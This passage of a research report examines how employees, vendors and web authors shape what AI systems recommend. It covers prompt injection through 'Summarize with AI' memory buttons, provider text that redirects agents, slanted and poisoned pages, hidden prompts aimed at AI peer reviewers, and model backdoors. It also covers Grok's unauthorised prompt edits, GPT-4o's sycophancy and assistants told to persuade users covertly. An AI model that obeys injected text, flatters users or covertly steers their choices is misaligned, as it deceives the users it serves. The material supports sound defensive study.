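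The new 2017 definition also covered people who cause harm by accident, such as a clerk who emails a file to the wrong address. But it made people who deliberately break a rule without meaning harm harder to classify. An example is an engineer who causes a leak by switching off a slow security check to meet a deadline. The older definition required only intentional misuse of access, so he would have counted as a malicious insider even though he wished no one harm. Under the 2017 wording, he acted neither maliciously nor, in the ordinary sense, unintentionally.

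CERT's definition can still cover him if "unintentionally" describes the harm and not the act. CERT probably meant it this way, and BMC seems to read it this way too, since it writes "non-malicious (unintentional)" as if the two words meant the same. But then "unintentional" covers both someone who pressed the wrong button and someone who carried out a plan.

CISA's definition doesn't have this gap. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* quotes the definition, under which an insider may use authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly, to bring harm to the organization's mission, resources, personnel" and other assets. A hospital's mission is to treat patients well, so the specialist's pages could fall under this definition if they led to worse choices of monitor.

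Broad definitions have drawbacks, though. SANS observes that most people take "insider threat" to mean a trusted person who does harm on purpose, whatever the official definitions include. In their research review *Insider Threat Detection*, Jordan Schoenherr and Robert Thomson object that under very broad definitions every employee could be an insider threat. So even if a definition includes the specialist, the hospital still needs to know what kind of case hers is.

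### Where the usual classes put a deliberate, well-meant act

Most schemes sort insiders into some or all of four classes. Malicious insiders want to do damage or take something. Negligent insiders ignore precautions, and accidental ones make mistakes. Compromised insiders are people whose accounts an outsider has taken over, or whom an outsider has pressured into helping.

CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on September 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes insider threats as malicious conduct, negligence or unintentional actions. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust classifies them as malicious, negligent or compromised in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

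*Seven Science-Based Commandments* gives fuller descriptions, which it adapts from a 2017 list by the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology. From most to least frequent, its classes are:

- careless insiders, who break security rules without meaning to because they lack awareness, training or time;
- negligent insiders, who "intentionally evade security measures" for convenience, or in a misguided attempt to get more done;
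- malicious insiders, who also evade security measures intentionally, but for money, for revenge, or out of "a misguided sense of idealism";
- coerced insiders, who give in to blackmail or intimidation.

On this list, negligent and malicious insiders both act deliberately and differ only in their reasons. Sincere belief in a cause outside the job counts as a form of malice. An employee who gets round a rule to expose wrongdoing is therefore classed as malicious, while one who gets round the same rule to finish more work is classed as negligent, even though the first may be far more certain of doing right.

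The specialist holds a firm belief and receives a fee, and on this list either could make her malicious. But the descriptions of both negligent and malicious insiders require evading a security measure, and she evaded none. The article's opening paragraph mentions "well-meaning rule breakers" alongside malicious, negligent and coerced insiders, but the article gives them no class of their own. She would not belong in such a class anyway, because she broke no rule.

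SecureWorld mentions a partly similar real case, in which CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. SecureWorld calls this an "everyday, credentialed, non-malicious risk". The upload was deliberate, so it wasn't accidental, and the exception makes it harder to call negligent.

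Sorting people by motive is also difficult in practice. Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint told SecureWorld that when an insider uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether the cause is malice, a mistake or a compromised account. His list omits someone who acted deliberately and saw nothing wrong with it.

Employers and staff may also judge the same conduct differently. Schoenherr and Thomson cite a survey of 500 IT leaders and 4,000 employees. It found that 61% of the leaders believed employees had put information at risk maliciously, while 91% of the employees believed they had not intentionally done so. Both groups could be right, since a few offenders in each company would be enough to convince its IT leader. But some of the gap could come from employees who acted deliberately but didn't think they were putting information at risk.

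A person's motives can also change. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* reports that of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, all but one appear to have entered government employment with no intention of spying. Money troubles, grievances or divided loyalties came later. Spies are an extreme group, but they show why a control is weak if it relies on a one-time judgment that someone is sincere.

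### Research on people who break rules without malice

Academic research is more specific than official guidance about insiders who knowingly break security policy but mean no harm. *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) gives such violations four features: the act is intentional, the employee benefits from it but has no malicious intent, the employee breaks the rule voluntarily, and the act may cause damage or a security risk. A typical example is an employee who writes a password on a note beside the screen to save time, knowing that the policy forbids it.

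Guo and colleagues built a model of why people break security rules without meaning harm and tested it with a survey of computer users at work. Respondents were more inclined to commit a violation if it would help them do their job, if they saw little risk in it, if their workgroup accepted it, and if it fitted their self-image. Neither their attitude to the security policy nor the punishment they expected had a significant influence.

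The survey measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. Its result about punishment still matters for choosing a remedy. Insider-threat programmes took deterrence from efforts to prevent fraud and theft, and deterrence works on people who think of themselves as offenders. Someone who sees a shortcut as part of doing the job well has less reason to think a warning about misconduct applies to them.

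Guo and colleagues come close to describing the specialist. She acted deliberately and without malice, and she stands to gain. But their third feature is rule-breaking, and she had permission to add to the library. If the hospital had required a second reviewer for any guidance written by a paid consultant, and she had skipped that step because she was sure of her facts, she would fit all four features.

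*Beyond deterrence* (Willison and Warkentin, 2013) describes a scale with three positions. The first covers people who fail to comply without choosing to, for instance by forgetting. The second covers people who choose not to comply but mean no harm, such as those who put off making backups. The third covers intentional, malicious abuse. The engineer with the deadline fits the second position, although the scale still measures departures from a policy.

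Willison and Warkentin wanted more research on malicious insiders. They thought recent studies had concentrated on non-malicious failures and had explained them by poor training, low motivation, weak commitment to the employer or individual oversights. These are all shortcomings, whereas the specialist is well trained and highly motivated, and her commitment to a product is the reason for concern.

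Management researchers study a related kind of conduct, in which employees do harm out of loyalty. Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham, in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2011), called it unethical pro-organizational behaviour. It covers acts that employees intend to benefit their organisation or its members, but that violate the law or widely shared standards of proper conduct. The definition excludes mistakes and acts meant only to benefit the employee.

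In a questionnaire published a year earlier, Umphress, Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees, among other things, whether they would withhold negative information about their company's products from customers if it helped the company. A manufacturer's web editor does something close to this when writing product pages for AI systems to read. The researchers found that employees who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours. Neither trait looks like a warning sign, since most employers would welcome both.

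This research also shows a limit of the insider-threat definitions, which cover only harm to the organisation. When a loyal employee slants a company's shopping assistant towards the company's own goods, the company benefits at its customers' expense. CERT's definition would apply only if the slant could also harm the company, for example by causing a scandal. This limit is harder to see in the hospital case because the interests of the patient and the organisation largely coincide.

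| Kind of person | Acts deliberately | Wants to do harm | Stands to gain | Breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | Yes | Usually; some lists also include idealists | Often | Yes |
| Negligent insider | Often | No | Saves time or effort | Yes |
| Accidental insider | No | No | No | Sometimes, without knowing it |
| Compromised insider | No, or only under pressure | No, but the outsider does | No | Sometimes |
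| Non-malicious violator (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employee acting unethically for the organisation | Yes | No | Perhaps, through the organisation | Breaks the law or an ethical standard |
| The diabetes specialist | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Schoenherr and Thomson propose rating each case on several scales instead of assigning it to one class. The scales cover severity, intentionality, the kind of workplace norm the employee violated, and ethicality, which concerns the ethical motives behind the act. Because intentionality and ethicality are separate, an assessor can record that someone acted on purpose and for decent reasons, which a single label such as "negligent" or "malicious" would not show. In the specialist's case, the norm would still be hard to classify. The closest fit is the expectation that clinical guidance covers the alternatives fairly, which a security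 team is poorly placed to judge.

### Threat sources and catalogues of motive

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* has a more general version of the same problem, because its only classes for people are adversarial and accidental. The engineer who switched off the security check was not an adversary, and "accidental" fits him only if his error was judging that the check could wait. A generous assessor might accept that. The argument is harder to make about the specialist, who could be right that A is the best monitor for most patients.

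NIST describes adversarial sources as those that "seek to exploit the organization's dependence on cyber resources". Taken literally, this almost describes her, because she knows that her colleagues rely on the assistant and hopes to reach them through it. But NIST has assessors rate an adversary's intent, and even the lowest rating is hostile. For accidental sources, assessors estimate the range of effects instead. Classing her as accidental would misdescribe her conduct, but it would be more useful because the hospital would then estimate how many recommendations her pages could affect.

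Some catalogues list motives in more detail. Intel (2015) lists ten for threat agents, the people and groups that might threaten a company. They include disgruntlement, notoriety, coercion, ideology, organisational gain and accident. Intel cautions that a motivation "does not necessarily signify hostile intent", since harmful actions may be unintentional. An assessor could therefore class a campaigner under ideology and a vendor under organisational gain without judging either to be malicious. But Intel still defines the motive as the reason someone "has taken a harmful action", so the assessor has to establish the harm first, and in cases of slanted advice the harm is often in dispute.

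The Insider Threat Matrix is a newer and much larger catalogue, written by practitioners and run by an organisation called Forscie. It has more than 800 entries in five categories: motive, means, preparation, infringement and anti-forensics (ways of hiding evidence). Proofpoint, a security company that sponsors it, says the Matrix helps investigators work out what happened and why.

An entry for conflict of interest would describe the specialist's consulting fee, and one for mistaken belief would describe her if she turned out to be wrong about A. Neither would help an investigation much. The Matrix traces how an insider gets from a motive to an infringement, and she infringed no policy. Her means were an ordinary staff account, and her preparation was writing two pages. She hid nothing, having put the fee on the hospital's register.

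### Insiders at AI developers, and people with no access at all

Guidance on insider threats has begun to mention AI, mostly as a tool for deceiving staff. CISA's 2026 revision of its guide, the first since 2020, added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld points out that the guide does not cover the risk created by AI systems inside an organisation. Haber warns that AI agents with broad permissions can expose data or act "beyond their intended scope" without anyone intending it.

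*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that companies building the most advanced models adopt insider-threat programmes, strict access controls and tamper-proof logs. It names four groups that might tamper with a model: nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. Its examples all involve hostile tampering. An attacker might train a model to write insecure code when it meets a trigger phrase, or give it a secret loyalty so that it schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger. The paper describes insiders as people who could mount a damaging campaign, which poorly fits an employee who adjusts a model in good faith.

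Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity is broader than their examples. An AI system has integrity if it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behaviour, whatever the motive for them. A model would therefore lack integrity if a developer's employee secretly adjusted it to favour a charity she believed in and the change compromised its behaviour. The same would be true if a manager approved the change but kept it secret, because a modification need not be both secret and unauthorized. If a company announced that its model favoured the company's own products, the model would still meet the definition, however much that preference harmed users.

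They consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because developers can detect it fairly easily in standard evaluations. Developers might miss a bias towards one of three respectable glucose monitors, since few would think to test for it.

Insider frameworks fit AI developers and the hospital library reasonably well because the people involved have accounts and employers. But much context shaping requires neither an account nor an employer. For example, the company that makes monitor A can rewrite its public product pages, and an assistant that searches the web will read them. CERT's definition excludes the company because it has no authorised access to the hospital's assets. CISA's definition includes people who merely know about an organisation's assets, but the harm must still come through authorised access.

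Booth would extend the term "insider" to include vendors, partners and AI agents. On that view, the hospital's assistant is an insider with legitimate access and considerable influence over clinicians, and the manufacturer is an outsider who has influenced it. Insider guidance has long recognised that employees can do harm under outside influence, but its examples of such outsiders are blackmailers, foreign intelligence services and thieves with stolen passwords. None of these resembles a manufacturer that describes its products accurately and enthusiastically on its website.

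## How much can outside parties change what an AI system recommends?

The effect of a manufacturer's public pages on an assistant's recommendations depends mostly on what the text says or leaves out. In experiments, polishing an accurate page has usually had little effect, but leaving out a serious drawback or addressing instructions to the model has sometimes changed most of the recommendations.

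### From a web page to a decision

Suppose the maker of monitor A rewrites its product page, and a clinician asks the assistant which monitor suits a patient. The assistant may answer from what its model learned in training, or it may search. If it searches, a search engine returns pages and a ranking program picks a few for the model's context. The model writes an answer from those pages and may cite some of them. The clinician then follows the answer, checks it or ignores it.

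An AI system's answer can cite a page only if the system searches the web, the search retrieves the page, and the model then cites it. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) multiplies the probabilities of these three steps to get the chance of a citation. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 50%, the page is cited in 5% of answers. Rewriting the page so that the model cited it every time it was retrieved would raise that only to 10%. In one audit that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs.

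Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of editing one's own content so that AI answer engines cite or recommend it more. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies sell it as a service. For example, a chair company might hire a GEO firm to generate text that matches many phrasings of a question about the best office chair, then post it on the company's site and on outside platforms such as Reddit. A shopper who asks an AI that question, wanting neutral advice, could then see the company's chair recommended with no "sponsored" label.

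### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Companies can skip the search by getting their text into an assistant's stored memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying this through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Its security researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

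Each button is a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks the assistant to summarize the page, as the button's label says, and to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive versions added advertising copy about the company's products. If the assistant complies, the saved note can influence its answers weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

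The company writes the request, but the assistant receives it as a message from the user, who is one of its principals. Once the assistant saves it, the note looks like the user's own preference, even though the user agreed only to a summary.

Microsoft said every case involved real companies, and described them as "Legitimate businesses, not threat actors". Yet it named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and filed it under two ATLAS techniques, LLM Prompt Injection and AI Agent Context Poisoning. It also listed an ATT&CK technique for malicious links, and referred to "the attacker's" content in its note on context poisoning. Microsoft evidently classified the businesses by their method, although ATLAS describes its techniques as things an adversary does.

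The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many readers clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any later recommendation changed. It demonstrated the method with an invented website, which ended up in an assistant's saved memories. But it said that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical.

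Microsoft also did not establish what the companies thought they were doing. It traced the practice to freely available tools such as CiteMET, advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimization, means improving a site's ranking in search results). A blogger who installed one might sincerely consider the blog trustworthy and see the request as no worse than asking readers to bookmark it. The button's label still hides half of what the button does, so the method is deceptive even if the blog deserves the trust. One prompt promoted a domain that people could easily confuse with a well-known site, which is harder to explain innocently. The companies had a commercial interest, but that doesn't settle whether they were sincere.

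### What a provider's directions can achieve

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving*, measured how far a provider could influence a decision by writing text for the user's agent to read. They tested an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 on choices such as consumer purchases, travel and software, each with three options. The provider of one option could attach such text, but could not alter the facts about any option, see the user's private information or change what the agent was allowed to do.

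Another language model played the user and made the final decision. Each condition had 144 task blocks, one for each combination of 24 kinds of task, two user profiles and three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the provider's option was better than its rivals, and at the hardest it was worse on quality and cost. The researchers repeated the test with six models as the user and in three environments, which differed mainly in how the agent obtained information about the user. They counted a success only when the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's option.

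| Environment | Chosen with neutral provider text | Chosen with the full directions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

These are averages over the six simulated users, with gains calculated before rounding. The directions raised the provider's share in all 18 combinations of user model and environment.

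The agent was directed to keep the provider's option at the centre of the comparison, connect it with what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The connection to the user had the largest additional effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the option's share rose from 11.8% to 43.8% when the agent was told only to keep it central, and to 79.9% when the agent was also told to connect it to the user. The provider knew nothing about the user, so the agent drew on its own knowledge to find reasons that would appeal to them.

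A follow-up test, which replayed saved proposals to simulated users, suggests that these reasons mattered more than length. Roughly doubling the length of proposals that lacked the personal connection raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%. Users accepted 90.7% of proposals that correctly matched the option to their needs, and they rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration.

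Longer conversations produced smaller effects. In 25 tasks with up to five exchanges, such as deciding whether to join an event or take on unpaid work, full approval rose from two tasks (8%) to six (24%). The share of tasks in which at least one of the agent's replies materially supported the provider's goal rose much more, from 32% to 92%.

Simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. With neutral text in TGL, they chose the provider's option between 1.4% and 35.4% of the time, depending on which model played the user. Real shoppers also leave, compare prices elsewhere and ask their friends. Wang and colleagues say their rates describe behaviour in the benchmark and are not estimates for real people. Every option also met the user's core requirements, so the experiment tested steering between plausible choices. The provider's option did less well when it was the weakest of the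 three, even with the full directions.

Commercial assistants have shown smaller effects. In an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues that Martinez reviews, text written to manipulate a model's preferences raised the recommendation rate for an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The products tested have since changed.

Wang and colleagues wrote their directions to redirect the agent. No real provider took part, so the study can't show how sincere providers are. It does distinguish two easily confused kinds of permission. A provider may publish whatever it likes about its own product, but that doesn't give it authority to direct someone else's agent.

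### Why ordinary optimisation does less

Most companies that optimise their pages add statistics, quotations or clearer headings and hope that the model will prefer the result, without writing to the agent directly. The best-known estimate of the benefit, "up to 40%", comes from the 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced GEO. According to Martinez, the researchers gave a model five pages already found by a search and edited one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, with earlier text counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%. The experiment did not test whether the edit helped anyone find the page or whether anyone clicked on it.

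*C-SEO Bench* (2025) was a broader test, covering product recommendation and question answering in six subject areas, and its results were mostly negative. According to Martinez, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. Some rewrites lowered a page's rank. Moving a page higher in the model's context, as traditional search optimisation tries to do, had a larger effect than most rewriting.

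*C-SEO Bench* also varied how many competitors used the same method. As more of them adopted it, the gains shrank towards zero, because one page can only take a larger share of an answer from the others. An experiment with only one seller optimising will therefore overstate what that seller can expect once its rivals do the same.

Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. *SAGEO Arena*, another benchmark that Martinez reviews, put the search and ranking steps back into the test, with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Optimising only the body text cut a page's presence among the top 20 search results by about 9% and final citations by 6%.

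Evidence about what users do after a recommendation is even more limited. In a study of one website's logs, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owners optimised some of its pages, but visits to the untouched pages grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. After allowing for this growth, a statistical model estimated that optimisation increased visits 1.82-fold, but a check using a false start date raised doubts about whether that effect was real.

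Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results for sellers in *GEO-BENCH*, a benchmark unrelated to an earlier set of test queries with almost the same name. They compared 15 ways of editing an item's description, using 729 items that a language model ranked in short lists. The strongest plain rewrite, which combined several styles, moved items up by 12.5% of the greatest possible climb, or about one place in a list of ten. It also raised the share of items ranked first from 9% to 31%.

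An adversarial method that repeatedly tested new wording on the ranking model and kept what worked gained 17.9%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Suffixes calculated from the ranking model's internal weights gained at most 3.1%, because the attacker did not know the exact prompt in use. That was less than a fluent copywriter gained with no technical access.

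These figures come mainly from a small open model, and the same rewrite gained only 8.2% on GPT-4o-mini. The scoring method matters even more. When Nimase and colleagues scored the same attack texts with their shared evaluation script instead of the attack's own, the average gain fell from 25% to 5%. *C-SEO Bench* and *GEO-BENCH* test many of the same rewriting styles, so some of the difference between their results may come from how each one prompts the model to rank.

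Nimase and colleagues also tested whether filters could catch the edits. They asked a second model whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6% of untouched descriptions, it flagged 31% of the strongest plain rewrites and 10% of those in an authoritative style. It missed most of the edits that had moved an item to first place. The question may be part of the difficulty, since manufacturers often write the same sentence both to inform buyers and to rank well. A simple list of promotional words caught 74% of the strongest rewrites.

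In these experiments, language models edited the text as the researchers instructed, so there was no seller whose sincerity anyone could assess. Researchers call plain rewriting "white-hat", but that label describes the method, and the resulting text may still be false. Martinez points out that Aggarwal and colleagues did not strictly require added statistics to be accurate, and proposes tests for when optimisation is acceptable.

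### What happens when a page leaves out the drawback

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of the diabetes specialist, whose two pages left out price and pump compatibility. The researchers built 600 shopping cases with products such as baby monitors, office chairs and air purifiers. In each case they picked products that were not the best choice for the buyer, often because the products failed a firm requirement, and rewrote one seller-controlled page about one of them. The rest of the material stayed truthful, and the model received all of it.

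The experiment also included a truthful rewrite that followed the same template as the slanted ones but kept the product's supported claims and its main drawback. Replacing the slanted text with this balanced text on the same facts, while keeping the queries the same, gives a neutral comparison that isolates the effect of the slant. The table gives the share of cases in which the model ranked the flawed product in its top three.

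| Seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Truthful rewrite | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Question-and-answer page that leaves out the drawback | 80.8% | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| Profile that stresses popularity | 79.3% | 73.4% | 89.0% |
| Selective comparison with other products | 84.0% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| Page with text addressed to the AI | 76.3% | 81.3% | 95.5% |

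The largest increase over the truthful rewrite was 83.2 percentage points, for a page that combined every kind of manipulation. But pages that hid a drawback had nearly as large an effect, and on two of the three models the selective comparison had a larger effect than text addressed to the AI. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model and the most resistant, still put the flawed product in its top three in 72.6% of cases on average, up from 4.6%.

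A sincere manufacturer whose page used the same words and left out the same drawback would change the recommendation just as much, but real manufacturers would probably have a smaller effect. Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write the slanted pages and built each one around the requirement that the product failed. Someone who likes the product would miss some of those requirements and mention others in passing. The tests also started after retrieval, so they skipped the steps at which many real pages drop out.

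Telling the model to disregard instructions inside the sources barely helped. On Gemma, it reduced the flawed products' average top-three rate from 79.6% to 77.4%, because most of the slanted pages contained no instructions. Making the model check each important claim against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking helped more, but reduced the rate only to 49.9%. Babcock and Loewenstein's negotiators benefited from a similar exercise, in which they had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

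### Recommendations on other people's pages

GEO firms also post on forums and review sites, where a recommendation looks like a customer's opinion. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested how little text it takes to influence deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. The researchers found that, across 176 questions on 11 topics, the agents kept returning to the same few public pages, many of them on Reddit.

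They then took the search excerpt from one such page and added about 13 words recommending an item of their choice. Three open research agents received the altered excerpt in 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, their reports named the promoted item 38% to 51% of the time. Across all runs, including those in which the excerpt never came up, the rate was 22% to 37%. The researchers altered the search results on their own machines and posted nothing online, so they could not run the full test on commercial agents.

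One of the test sentences recommended a nonexistent restaurant for its authentic Mexican food. A happy customer could have written it, and nothing in its wording showed that the restaurant was fake. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of medical supplement forums said that people were already trying this technique there. The moderators regarded these people as bad actors, but the study does not identify them.

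The Chinese newspaper Beijing Youth Daily's investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026; roughly, "The information contest behind one AI recommendation") describes a typical job that clients pay generative engine optimization (GEO) firms to do. The firm chooses which assistants to target, lists the questions customers might ask, and prepares and places articles. It then asks the assistants again. If the client's brand now appears with the desired description, the firm has met the basic terms of the job.

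Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital-industry association, told the newspaper that many clients are small or new brands. They can't afford advertising on the big platforms, and assistants seldom mention them otherwise. Such a company could sincerely believe it was correcting an unfair omission. The same trade has also produced fake product tests, nonexistent experts presented as doctors at leading hospitals, and an imaginary smart wristband that reached AI recommendation lists. A contractor that invents a doctor isn't acting in good faith, but the client that pays for the text may be, because it may not know what the contractor has posted.

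### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Academic authors have tried to influence AI systems too. In July 2025, The Japan Times reported that the newspaper Nikkei had found hidden prompts in 17 research papers from 14 universities in eight countries. The papers were preprints, which are posted publicly before peer review. The prompts were in white text or tiny type so that human readers would miss them but AI tools would still read them.

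*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) audited 18 preprints with hidden prompts aimed at AI reviewers. Ten contained requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three contained detailed guidance on which strengths to praise.

One co-author, an anonymous professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended hiding AI prompts in papers as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use A.I.", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The complaint is reasonable, since authors spend months on a paper and expect a person to read it. Satoshi Tanaka, a research-integrity expert at Kyoto Pharmaceutical University, called the professor's explanation a "poor excuse", according to infoDOCKET's *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity*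 (2025). Lin objected that the prompts consistently served their authors' interests.

The wording supports Lin. A trap for careless reviewers only needs to make an AI-written review recognisable, for instance by having it include an odd phrase. A request for praise produces a favourable review, which the author has little reason to report. The professor may still have believed the explanation, and one professor cannot speak for the other papers' authors. But the instructions would have had the same effect on a reviewer's AI tool whether they were meant as a trap or to gain an advantage.

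That effect may have been small. *Publish to Perish* (2025) includes a simple test of one of the prompts. The model rated the paper very highly even without the prompt, and with the prompt it still included negatives despite being told to leave them out. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that other controlled studies have found hidden instructions to raise ratings, with large differences between models. It also cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Authors routinely polish their prose, and few would consider it manipulation.

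In 2026, the organisers of a major AI conference, the 40th Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, hid prompts in papers to identify reviewers who had handed the job to an AI. The prompts contained instructions for language models to put telltale phrases into a review, but none about the verdict on the paper. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the method was effective, but some scientists said it eroded trust.

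## How do people who build, run or write for AI models shape them in good faith?

The organisers who hid those prompts were responsible for the reviews they were checking. Much of the influence on AI models comes from people with similar responsibilities, such as the developers who train a model, the staff who maintain its instructions and the companies that offer it to customers. Threat models usually trust these people and often leave out the users and writers whose data and text a model later learns from. Motives are hard to establish in both groups because often the only evidence is what an employer said afterwards.

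### Edits to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company removed it.

If Babuschkin was right, the employee made the edit deliberately and with good intentions, but without permission. The employee may also have hoped for approval, since the line protected their own boss, but nobody has documented that motive. Babuschkin was also defending his company, so his account is less than ideal evidence of what the employee was thinking.

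On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Its statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made the change, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted its code review for prompt changes "was circumvented". The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also called the February change unauthorised.

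xAI called the edit unauthorized, which doesn't explain why someone made it. The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Whoever edited the prompt may have believed that Grok was ignoring a real atrocity, or may have wanted to embarrass the company. Grok's replies would have looked the same in either case. xAI could choose a remedy without knowing the motive. It promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

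In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that a software update had accidentally restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Somebody had written those instructions on purpose. Their wording suggests that the writer wanted Grok to be blunt and engaging, and nothing in it suggests that the writer wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

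### How user approval made ChatGPT flatter people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update was authorised, but it made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the failure on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Developers adjust a trained model with reward signals, scores that determine which answers training favours. In one update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company considered it separately.

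The update then scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the scores and the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new signal had just trained the model to give answers that people liked. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model still told users when they were mistaken.

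OpenAI said it had wanted to make better use of user feedback. It also had a financial interest in the result, because it earns more when people enjoy ChatGPT and come back. No published evidence shows that anyone at the company knowingly made the model less honest to make it more popular. Users who clicked the feedback buttons also shaped the model, though most of them probably thought they were only rating an answer.

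### Assistants with something to sell

A company that runs an assistant can also give it an aim that its users don't share. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far such an aim can change what people choose. In two experiments, 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States picked a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

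Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A participant who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
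| Assistant that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade users to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

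Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference to the sponsored books' share when the assistant stayed neutral. The share more than doubled when the assistant was told to persuade, with no significant difference between the five models. Labels and a warning lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, but this drop could have been due to chance. Telling the assistant to hide its purpose made it less persuasive, because it stopped using some of its techniques, but also made participants less likely to notice the persuasion.

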